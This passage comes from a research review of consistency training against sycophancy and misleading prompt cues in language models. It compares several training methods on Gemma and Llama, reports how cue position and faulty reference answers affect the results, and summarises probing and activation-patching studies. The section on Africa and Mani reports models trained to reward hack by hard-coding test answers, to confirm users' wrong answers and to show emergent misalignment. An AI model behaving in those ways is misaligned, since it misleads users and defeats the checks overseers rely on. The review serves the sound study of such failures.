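| Llama, BCT | 35.0 | 42.1 | 58.0 | 5.6 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6 | 32.6 | 61.8 | 2.8 | 37.4 | 41.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4 | 34.8 | 63.8 | 2.8 | 39.0 | 44.6 | 23.8 |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0.5 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 21.1 |

Every method worked much better on the trained cue than on the others. ACT and AttCT reduced following of the trained cue by about half and following of held-out cues by between 11% and 23%. RMCT reduced following of the trained cue by 81% and 92% in the two models, and following of held-out cues by 48% and 55%. BCT reduced following of held-out cues by 23% in Gemma but did not reduce it in Llama, where the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.0 to +3.9 points. Gupta and colleagues had predicted in writing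 that BCT would transfer best on Gemma.

The pattern across cues only partly matches the one in Chua's study. Irrelevant facts lost more than half of their influence under every method in both models, as they did in GPT-3.5. BCT again did little to reduce the influence of arguments. But the influence of the wrongly labeled example, which had fallen most in GPT-3.5, showed no clear change with BCT, ACT or AttCT. Different models and prompts could explain this. For instance, Chua's prompt included an instruction not to anchor on the planted answer, which Gupta's lacked. The ranking of held-out cues in one study poorly predicts the ranking in another.

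After BCT, Llama followed arguments 74.3% of the time, up from 50.9%, although arguments never appear in the training data. This matters because consistency training seemed unlikely to have that effect. Llama's accuracy without cues fell only from 55.1% to 53.2%, so general damage to the model is an unlikely cause. At first sight, reliance seems to have moved from suggestions to arguments.

At least part of the increase in held-out cue following after BCT probably comes from the fine-tuning itself and not from learning to ignore suggestions. As a self-training control, Gupta and colleagues trained each model on the same answers and instruction data as BCT, but with the cues removed. This made both models follow held-out cues more often, by 12 points in Llama. Self-training had also made GPT-3.5 follow arguments more often.

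The control also changes how the BCT results from the two studies should be interpreted. The table shows how much models followed held-out cues on average, using each study's own measure.

| Model | Before training | After self-training | After BCT | BCT divided by self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (BRR) | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6 | 57.4 | 42.1 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1 | 54.5 | 42.1 | 0.77 |

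Compared with the original models, BCT appears to transfer well in GPT-3.5, weakly in Gemma and not at all in Llama. Compared with the controls, it lowers held-out cue following by 23% to 29% in all three. The close agreement may be partly luck, since the measures and cues differ, but it suggests that adding the cue to the training prompts has a fairly steady effect, while fine-tuning itself ranges from helpful to harmful. The instruction data may be one reason for that range. Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write its own responses, whereas the responses in Gupta's data came from other models.

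On Llama, BCT brought no benefit on new cues over the original model, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who would otherwise leave the model alone. The comparison with the control matters more for a developer who was going to fine-tune anyway.

### The preference for answering D

RMCT's lead on Gemma needs to be corrected for a bias toward answer D. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that favors D will rarely follow a cue that names A, B or C, so it can appear to resist cues without being any less sensitive to them.

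The objective permits this because RMCT compares the rate of the cued answer with and without the cue, and a model that always answers D has the same rate in both cases. At most of the learning rates Gupta and colleagues tried on Gemma, the model ended up giving one letter almost every time. They excluded those versions, but the one they kept still had a strong preference for one letter.

To measure its effect, they adjusted the original model's answer probabilities so that it chose each letter about as often as the trained model did on clean questions. They then measured how much less often the trained model followed cues than the adjusted one. The table gives this remaining reduction in percentage points. These figures are based on only the first token of the answer, so they don't exactly match the earlier ones, which used the full answer.

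| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 32.4 | 16.4 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| ACT | 23.3 | 10.9 | 28.0 | 6.9 |
| AttCT | 22.4 | 8.6 | 26.5 | 5.4 |
| RMCT | 23.7 | 18.9 | 41.2 | 19.4 |

On Gemma, RMCT's advantage over BCT on held-out cues shrinks to 2.5 points, and BCT is now ahead on the trained cue. On Llama, RMCT keeps a clear lead on both kinds of cue. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of RMCT with an extra reward for keeping the clean answers close to their original rates. This version had no strong letter preference on Gemma, and its remaining reduction on held-out cues was 20.0 points, about the same as plain RMCT's. The letter preference therefore inflated RMCT's raw score, but RMCT still seems to transfer somewhat better than the other methods.

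### Changing the BCT recipe

Changes to BCT's training recipe made as much difference as the choice of method. When Gupta and colleagues varied the position of the training cue, the rate of following held-out cues after BCT fell from 42.1% to 29.2% in Gemma and from 42.1% to 34.5% in Llama. This supports Chua's finding that variety in the trained cue helps with other types of cue. But some of the held-out cues come after the answer options, so part of the gain may come from training with cues in those positions. Accuracy without cues also fell to 36.9% in Gemma, compared with 40.6% for ordinary BCT and 45.4% for the original model.

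Another version of BCT, tested only on Gemma, had the best result on held-out cues, at 19.3%. It computed the loss only on the response, while the main version also trained the model to predict the prompt. It also left out the instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher, so it is unclear which of the three changes helped. Its MMLU accuracy was 53.6%, down from 59.6% for the original model.

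Each method in the main comparison used roughly the settings its authors chose, and these results show how much those settings matter. The comparison is good evidence that all four methods transfer incompletely, but weaker evidence about which objective is best.

### Transfer to other kinds of failure

The most ambitious claim for consistency training is that it makes a model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues tested this by asking a model the same question in ten paraphrases and measuring how much its answers varied. Learning to ignore suggestions did not make GPT-3.5 less sensitive to phrasing. The entropy of its answers, which is zero when all of them agree, was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or self-training. GPT-4's entropy was 0.76 bits, so GPT-3.5 had room to improve.

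Transfer to questions of opinion is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues tested their trained models on questions from Anthropic in which users state their views before asking for the model's. Llama agreed with the user 93.9% of the time before training and between 87.7% and 90.9% after BCT, ACT or AttCT. In Gemma, ACT and AttCT made almost no difference, but BCT lowered the rate from 84.8% to 46.6%. That version of Gemma had also lost eight points of MMLU accuracy, so some of the drop in agreement may reflect general damage to the model. Gautam and colleagues report that none of the consistency methods they tried worked on this benchmark.

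Gautam and colleagues also ran the widest test of transfer between failures, training Gemma-3-27B against one kind of failure at a time and testing each resulting model on four. The frustration score runs from 0 to 10 and measures how distressed the model's replies sound when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The jailbreak column and the final column cover harmful requests under two types of attack. Lower is better in every column.

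| Training | Sycophancy (BRR ratio) | Harmful compliance, jailbreaks | Frustration | Extra harmful compliance, second type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks cut the BRR ratio for sycophancy to 0.42, although the model had seen no suggested answers in training. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both failures involve a confident but misleading context, and that the model learned to resist such pressure in general. That explanation is doubtful, because training on jailbreaks didn't reduce compliance with jailbreaks, which went from 0.49 to 0.51 (second row from the bottom), so there is no sign that the model learned any resistance it could transfer. Fine-tuning the model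 on its own answers could account for some of the change in sycophancy. Gautam's table has no control for this, but in Gupta's smaller Gemma model, self-training without any cues produced two thirds of BCT's improvement on suggested answers.

Training against frustration raised harmful compliance from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is appropriate when a user rejects its answers but not when a user wants something dangerous. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning itself weakened the model's refusals, which can happen even with harmless data. But the other two trained models complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original did, so fine-tuning alone doesn't necessarily have this effect.

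If their explanation is right, consistency training teaches a model a way of responding as well as to ignore irrelevant text, both carry over to new cases, and the training helps only where that way of responding is appropriate. For suggested answers and most of the other cues tested, the appropriate response is to answer as if the cue weren't there. A reversal as large as the one for frustration is therefore less likely when a model is trained on one cue and tested on another than when it is trained on one kind of failure and tested on another. However, the evidence on kinds of failure comes from a single model, and Gautam and colleagues found that transfer from jailbreak training varied between models.

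## Correct cues, moved cues and faulty reference answers

The held-out tests of consistency training changed the type of cue. Testers can also make the cue correct, to detect a model that avoids whatever the user suggests, or move it, to detect one that ignores any text above the question. They can also vary the model's clean answer (its answer without the cue), which consistency training teaches it to reproduce even if that answer is bad.

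### When the cue is right

A wrong cue can do harm only on questions the model would otherwise get right, and a correct cue can help only on those it would get wrong, so comparing the two effects means comparing different questions. A model is probably easier to sway on questions it can't answer. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both kinds of cue on the same questions, all of which both the original and the trained model had answered wrongly without a cue. Each question appeared once with a cue naming the correct answer and once with a cue naming a wrong option that neither model had chosen. All the cues came before the answer options.

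| Model and method | Follows the correct cue | Follows the wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

The original models followed correct cues slightly more often than wrong ones, and training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount. The two drops differed by at most seven points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for AttCT on Llama, where the rate for correct cues fell more. Gemma with RMCT comes closest to an exception, because its remaining cue following favoured correct cues more than before, though it followed correct cues only 11% of the time.

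Gupta and colleagues counted a fix as selective if correct cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. Averaged over all the cue positions they tested, none of the eight combinations of model and method met this criterion. In seven of them, correct cues lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones. The ratio was even higher for BCT on Llama, where the model followed correct cues 14.6 points less often and wrong cues only 4.1 points less often.

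The direction of this result follows from the training objectives. The clean prompt contains no cue, so the target is the same whether the cue is right or wrong, and a model that ignores every cue minimizes the loss. If the correct answer is C but the model answers B on the clean prompt, BCT trains it to answer B even when the user suggests C. Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, BCT's target contradicted the suggestion on 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama. Suggestions were also right on only a fifth of the training questions, about as often as a random pick from four or five options, so nothing in the data would have taught the models to rely on them.

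How much this costs depends on how often users are right. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without a cue and $q$ the share of suggestions that are correct, and assume that suggestions are equally reliable on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't. On prompts with a suggestion, the fix changes accuracy by

$$(1-q)\,a\,d_{\text{wrong}} - q\,(1-a)\,d_{\text{correct}}$$

where $d_{\text{wrong}}$ is the drop in following wrong cues on questions the model knows, and $d_{\text{correct}}$ is the drop in following correct cues on questions it doesn't. For ACT on Llama, with the cue before the options, $a$ is about 0.55, $d_{\text{wrong}}$ about 0.32 and $d_{\text{correct}}$ about 0.48. The fix then raises accuracy only if users are right less than about 45% of the time. For a model with 90% accuracy and the same two drops, the threshold would be about 86%. These are rough figures, but they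 suggest that a lack of selectivity matters most on questions that the assistant finds hard.

The loss also occurs in larger models. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's. After training, the models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

### Targets that take the cue into account

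If BCT isn't selective because its targets ignore the cue, better targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds. The first, Bayes-BCT, treats the suggestion as evidence of a fixed reliability $r$. If the original model gives answer $c$ the probability $\pi_0(c \mid x)$ on the clean prompt and the user suggests $h$, the training target is a random draw from

$$p(c) \propto \pi_0(c \mid x)\,L(h \mid c), \qquad L(h \mid c) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } c = h \\ (1-r)/(K-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

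where $K$ is the number of options. Suppose there are four options, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and $r$ is 0.8. Suggesting the second option raises its probability to 0.84, while suggesting the third raises its probability to only 0.57. A model that learned this rule would give a suggestion some weight but still take its own view into account.

Gold-gated BCT uses the correct answers instead. When the model's clean answer is right, it stays as the target. When the clean answer is wrong but the user suggested the correct one, the correct answer becomes the target. The remaining questions are dropped. The table gives Gemma's results for this method and the self-training control, in percentage points averaged over cue positions.

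| Training | Drop in following wrong cues | Drop in following correct cues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, $r = 0.5$ | 23.4 | 30.8 | 1.32 |
| Bayes-BCT, $r = 0.8$ | 19.1 | 27.6 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |
| Self-training | 16.2 | 16.9 | 1.05 |

Both kinds of target preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but mostly because they weakened the fix overall. On Llama, neither clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues found a hint of the intended behavior when they compared cues on the same questions. After gold-gated training, Gemma still followed correct cues 21% of the time and wrong ones 11%.

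These models may have had too little basis for judging suggested answers. They answered without reasoning, so they couldn't work through one to check it. The original models' slight preference for correct cues also suggests that they could barely tell correct suggestions from wrong ones on questions they couldn't answer. A stronger model that reasons first might learn more from the same targets.

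### Moving the cue

Every training cue came before the question. To check whether the fix depended on this, Gupta and colleagues tested the models on 400 new questions, with suggestions in six wordings and four positions. The table shows how much each method reduced the following of wrong cues, relative to the original model. A negative number means that the trained model followed wrong cues more than the original did.

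| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
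| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

ACT and AttCT look like near-complete fixes when the cue comes first, but they have almost no effect when it comes last. Their average results for the trained cue show only partial success because they combine large effects at some positions with small effects at others. About two thirds of those test items had the cue somewhere other than the front.

Late cues also had a stronger effect before training. The original Gemma followed wrong cues 49% of the time when they came before the question and 88% of the time when they came at the end of the prompt. But this difference doesn't explain why the methods worked less well on late cues. When Gupta and colleagues compared only combinations of wording and position that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of cue following for cues before the options and 17% for cues after them.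 Wording mattered much less than position. For cues before the options, most methods worked about as well on three new wordings as on three from the family used in training.

RMCT on Llama was the exception, because it still removed most cue following when the cue was at the end of the prompt, and its preference for one answer letter was mild. RMCT on Gemma also seems to work when the cue comes after the options, but mostly because that model so often answers D. Gupta and colleagues recalculated its results, counting every wrong answer as following the cue and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. By that count, RMCT removed only 18% of cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end, less than BCT.

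The position effect may arise because these models process text from left to right. A cue at the front can affect how the model processes every later word of the question, while a cue at the end can affect only the last few words. A model that has learned to keep an early cue from altering its processing of the question has learned nothing about a cue that comes afterwards. This explanation would fit the results for ACT and AttCT, which match the model's internal processing of the question.

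However, training only with cues at the front doesn't always produce a fix this narrow. On Gemma, the BCT version with a higher learning rate and no loss on the prompt was trained this way, and it removed 98% of cue following when the cue was at the front and 85% when it was at the end.

The more obvious remedy is to vary the cue's position in training, which had worked for distractor sentences in SQuAD. When Gupta and colleagues spread BCT's training cues over all four positions, the reduction in following cues at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% in Gemma. In Llama, ordinary BCT had increased cue following at the end by 21%, while the varied training reduced it by 55%. But Llama's reduction at the front fell from 72% to 38%, so part of the effect shifted from the front to the end. The varied training also weakened the influence of correct cues, by 67 points in Gemma and 33 in Llama,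 more than ordinary BCT did.

Chua and colleagues varied the position of their training cues, so this problem should affect their GPT-3.5 results less. Position can also matter for other failures. Gupta and colleagues note that one of Gautam's models, trained with BCT against frustration, resisted a persona attack better when the persona's facts came before a question but worse when they came after it.

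### When the clean answer is at fault

Consistency training can only be as good as the clean answers it copies. In Gupta's BCT data, 45% of Gemma's target answers and 53% of Llama's were correct, so the training often taught the models to stick to wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied the more extreme case of a model whose ordinary behavior was already bad.

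They fine-tuned open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven consistency methods. Two were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model produced its own training labels, for example by picking the answer it was most confident in or by revising a first draft, and was then fine-tuned on them. The last two columns of the table give the average change in the rate of misbehavior, in percentage points.

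| Fault | Example | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Hard-coding the answers to a program's tests | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers on many topics after training on risky financial advice | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | Rating a restaurant highly because the review mentions its ambiance | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
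| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The spurious correlation is the kind of shortcut that debiasing researchers studied. The five methods in which the model writes its own labels changed reliance on it by an average of only 0.3 points. ACT and BCT changed reliance in opposite directions, and neither effect was consistent over 20 runs. Training a model to agree with itself does not discourage a shortcut that it uses every time.

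The large reductions in reward hacking may reflect damage to the models. They averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the other five methods left them at about 52%. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety, but a model that can no longer do a task also can't cheat at it. Damage is a less complete explanation for the emergent misalignment results, because that test excluded incoherent answers.

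Africa and Mani also derive a condition for when consistency makes a fault worse. It applies to methods that generate $k$ answers and keep the one with the highest score $S$. Let $M$ be 1 if an answer shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let

$$\eta(s) = P(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

be the chance that an answer with score $s$ is faulty. If $\eta$ rises with the score, the selected answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and the risk grows or stays the same as $k$ increases. If $\eta$ falls with the score, selection reduces the fault. For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and 60% of those are faulty, while only 20% of the low-scoring answers are. A random answer is then faulty 40% of the time. With three candidates, at least one has a high score 87.5% of the time, so the selected answer is faulty in $0.875 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times 0.2 = 55\%$ of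 cases.

This condition explained little. In most cases, $\eta$ was almost flat, and on reward hacking, generating a single answer usually worked about as well as choosing among several. Much of the improvement seems to come from fine-tuning the model on answers it wrote itself. A control that did only this reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, though emergent misalignment fell by less than a point on average. The control didn't increase sycophancy, so Africa and Mani attribute the increase in other runs to the extra steps of selecting or scoring answers.

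Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens behavior that stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes, and weakens behavior that varies. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while the reward hacks varied widely. To measure this, they compared labels from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, which differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. A difference between two models is only indirect evidence of how stable one model's behavior is.

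The increase in sycophancy appears to contradict the gains Irpan and colleagues found with BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani suggest the results differ because the models behaved differently before this training. Irpan's models were ordinary assistants whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers reinforced good behavior. The faulty models had already learned to agree with users, so their clean answers could contain the fault. Results from the five other methods support this explanation. Those methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but left it almost unchanged in the version already trained as an assistant.

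The explanation is less convincing for BCT and ACT. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so the model has no user's answer to agree with. The loss of general ability may have contributed to the increase, and the increase for BCT was not statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that BCT makes an ordinary assistant more sycophantic, but it gives a good reason to check a model's clean answers before training it to copy them.

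Taking the answers from a stronger model doesn't reliably avoid the problem. When Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the self-written labels in the reward-hacking experiment with labels from a 70-billion-parameter assistant, the fault decreased less, whereas labels from the original 8-billion-parameter assistant helped.

### Rewarding correct answers

A model can also be consistent but useless. In *Position*, a 2026 paper arguing for self-consistency as a general training goal, Pres, Li and colleagues warn that a model may avoid contradicting itself by becoming overly cautious. They suggest combining consistency training with an ordinary objective that rewards good answers. Consistency training does not use correct answers, but two other groups have used them to train models how to respond to cues.

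Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning on questions with two options. Each prompt included a claim that most people choose a certain option. The claim was right exactly half the time, so it carried no information about the correct answer. With four options, a cue that was right half the time would be worth following. Apart from a bonus for using the right format, the rewards were as follows:

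| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is right | $1$ | $-\gamma_2$ |
| Cue is wrong | $1 + \gamma_1$ | $-\gamma_1$ |

Wang and colleagues say that the best policy under these rewards is to ignore the cue. That holds only for certain values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. If the model thinks the cued option is correct with probability $p$, choosing it earns $p - (1-p)\gamma_1$ on average, and choosing the other option earns $(1-p)(1+\gamma_1) - p\gamma_2$. The cued option is the better choice when

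$$p > \frac{1 + 2\gamma_1}{2 + 2\gamma_1 + \gamma_2}$$

The threshold is one half only if $\gamma_2 = 2\gamma_1$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ were both 0.5, the model would have to be 57% sure that the cued option was correct before choosing it, so training on these rewards would make it slightly distrust cues.

On subjects left out of training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy when shown a wrong majority claim rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. Validation results on the training subjects suggest that part of such a gain comes from the model getting better at answering the questions.

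| Cue | Original, cue right | Original, cue wrong | Trained, cue right | Trained, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim (trained) | 71.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% | 68.7% |
| Expert claim | 69.5% | 60.5% | 89.4% | 74.0% |
| Irrelevant information | 78.8% | 45.9% | 81.7% | 73.9% |

Without a cue, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.8%. A model that ignored cues would be equally accurate whether they were right or wrong. For irrelevant information, a held-out cue, the gap between those two accuracies shrank from 33 points to 8, which is strong evidence of transfer. But the gap grew from 8 points to about 10 for the trained majority claim, and from 9 to 15 for the held-out expert claim. With only 246 validation questions, those two increases could be chance, but there is no sign that the model became less sensitive to either claim.

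Gupta and colleagues note that the training preserved accuracy when cues were right. But it removed the benefit of correct majority claims, which had raised the original model's accuracy five points above its score without cues. The trained model scored slightly lower with these claims than without them.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, aimed directly at selectivity. Two small models debated trivia questions, each producing several alternative replies at every turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for every correct answer in the turns that followed from it. The researchers then used preference training to teach a model to favor the higher-scoring replies. Some training examples rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and an equal number rewarded giving up a wrong one.

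The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give its accuracy on trivia before and after a user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Only to accept persuasion | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Only to resist persuasion | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
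| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist looked best on misinformation and hardly changed its answers when challenged, but its accuracy before the challenge had fallen by 29 points on average, with very large differences between runs. A test that only counted changed answers would not have detected this drop.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also built a test in which the other speaker was right half the time. Balanced training raised average accuracy on this test from 48.9% to 63.9% across three models. Training only to resist made models reject good corrections along with bad ones. When the 70-billion-parameter model debated a weaker one, balanced training raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and largely removed the effect of who spoke first.

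The balanced models tended to switch when they gave the proposed answer a high probability and their current answer a low one. Bayes-BCT's targets encode much the same rule, yet they didn't make Gupta's models selective. The type of training may partly explain this. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung in which preference training taught a model when to accept a claim, but supervised training on the same targets did not. The models in the debates could also exchange arguments. A bare "I think the answer is B" gives no argument, so a model can judge it only by what it already knows about the question.

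## What remains in the model after training

A model that stops following a shortcut or a cue may no longer detect it, or may still detect it but give it less weight. Its answers can look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the internals of debiased inference models and consistency-trained assistants. They found that much of what produced the errors is still there after training. The evidence varies in strength because some methods show only that a model holds certain information, while others alter part of the model and record how its answers change.

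### Reading the shortcut out of debiased models

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov examined debiased BERT models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of an example from a model's internal representation of it. Their probes used the single vector from which BERT predicts the inference label. One probe predicted whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, another whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise, and a third whether the hypothesis contained a negative word. Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the property.

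A probe's accuracy is a crude measure, because with enough data a probe can learn a property that is hard to read. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns. Suppose that someone has the representations $z_i$ of $N$ examples and must be told whether each has the property. With two equally common labels, this takes $N$ bits. But if the labels arrive in batches, a probe trained on the earlier batches can predict the next one, and the message only has to correct its uncertainty:

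$$L_{\text{online}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid z_i), \qquad C = \frac{N}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here $p_i(y_i \mid z_i)$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label $y_i$ before seeing it. The compression $C$ is 1 if the probe learns nothing, and it is higher when a few examples are enough for the probe to find the property. The training set for word overlap on MNLI has 18,542 labels. A compression of 3.2 shortens the message for these labels to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.9 shortens it to about 3,800.

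The table gives results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five training runs. The accuracy columns cover only the HANS pairs on which the heuristic is wrong.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
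| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Confidence regularization, BERT on a data subset | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary training on MNLI made the shortcuts easier to extract from the model than they were in pretrained BERT, and debiasing made them easier still. Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary one but also had higher compression, which means a probe could extract the shortcuts more easily. The probe's accuracy on overlap also rose, from 88.8% to between 91% and 94%.

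Mendelson and Belinkov also conclude that the harder training pushes a model away from a shortcut, the more of the shortcut its representations contain. Their correlations between compression (how easily the shortcut can be read from the representations) and gains on challenge sets support this only weakly. Six of the seven are positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, but each rests on only six to eight models, and none would pass a conventional significance test alone. Confidence regularization fits the pattern poorly, with one of the highest compressions for overlap but the smallest gain on HANS. On SNLI, two debiased models improved on HANS even though overlap was slightly harder to read from them than from the ordinary model. The correlation for negative words on MNLI was negative because the shortcut became easier to read from some models that did not improve on the hard test.

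Varying the strength of a single debiasing method gives more convincing evidence. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised $\gamma$, which sets the strength of debiased focal loss, from 1 to 4, the overlap and subsequence shortcuts became steadily easier to read from the model. To check whether debiasing makes everything easier to read, they also tested nine grammatical and surface properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. On average, these were slightly easier to read from debiased models than from the ordinary one, but the differences were mostly within the variation between runs.

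### Present in the model but not used

A probe shows that information is available in the model, but the model's answer may not depend on it. BERT's final layer could fail to use a feature that a probe easily detects, just as a person can notice that two sentences use the same words and still compare their meanings.

Debiasing may also make a shortcut easier for a probe to detect. A model has to detect word overlap to discount it, and more pressure to discount it may make the model detect it more sharply. Overlap may then still affect the answer, but in the opposite direction. Clark and colleagues' product-of-experts model missed many more of the entailed overlap pairs in HANS than ordinary BERT did, which suggests that high overlap had become a reason to answer "not entailed". A probe gives the same result whether the model ignores overlap or uses it in reverse.

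Earlier, in a 2019 paper on adversarial removal, Belinkov, Adam Poliak and others had tried to remove a shortcut from the representation itself. They trained an inference model against an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis alone, and adjusted the encoder to make the adversary fail. The resulting representations seemed less biased, with a small loss of accuracy, but a new classifier trained on the finished encoder could still recover some of the clues. An adversary's failure during training is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

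Work on the last layer suggests that removing information about the shortcut may be unnecessary. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson took classifiers that relied on shortcuts, froze all but the final layer, and retrained that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This matched or beat much more complex methods on standard benchmarks. The frozen layers still contained the shortcut, but they had also learned the features that matter for the task, and the final layer determined how much weight each feature received.

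If a shortcut can still be read from the model's representations, later training can easily restore its influence. Utama and colleagues saw something like this when they let debiasing revert to ordinary training in its last steps, and BERT returned to its original reliance on word overlap. Retraining the last layer also requires data in which the shortcut fails, so someone has to know what the shortcut is.

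### A few attention heads carry many cues

Researchers have used interventions to test what an assistant's answer depends on. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the attention heads through which a cue changes a model's answer. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with a cue, then replaced one head's output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the same prompt without the cue. If the answer switched back to the correct option, that head had carried some of the cue's effect. This technique, called activation patching, compares the same question with and without the cue, so the question's difficulty can't explain the result.

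Researchers tested four types of cue: a suggested answer, an answer planted as the model's own, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a solved example with a wrong label. They ranked the attention heads by how many answers each one restored when patched alone, then patched the top eight together. This restored between 69% and 92% of the answers that the cues had changed in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Patching eight random heads restored at most 8%.

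In a stricter test, Gupta and colleagues left out one cue type when choosing the heads, then patched those heads on the omitted type. In the two models they tested, the heads still restored 60% to 98% of the answers. The cues in this test therefore act through shared heads, even though some look like social pressure and others like faulty data.

The heads seem to have two roles. "Reader" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the cued option, and "writer" heads carry much of the cue's effect into the answer. These labels partly describe what the heads do without explaining why, because a head may attend to a letter just because the model is about to choose it.

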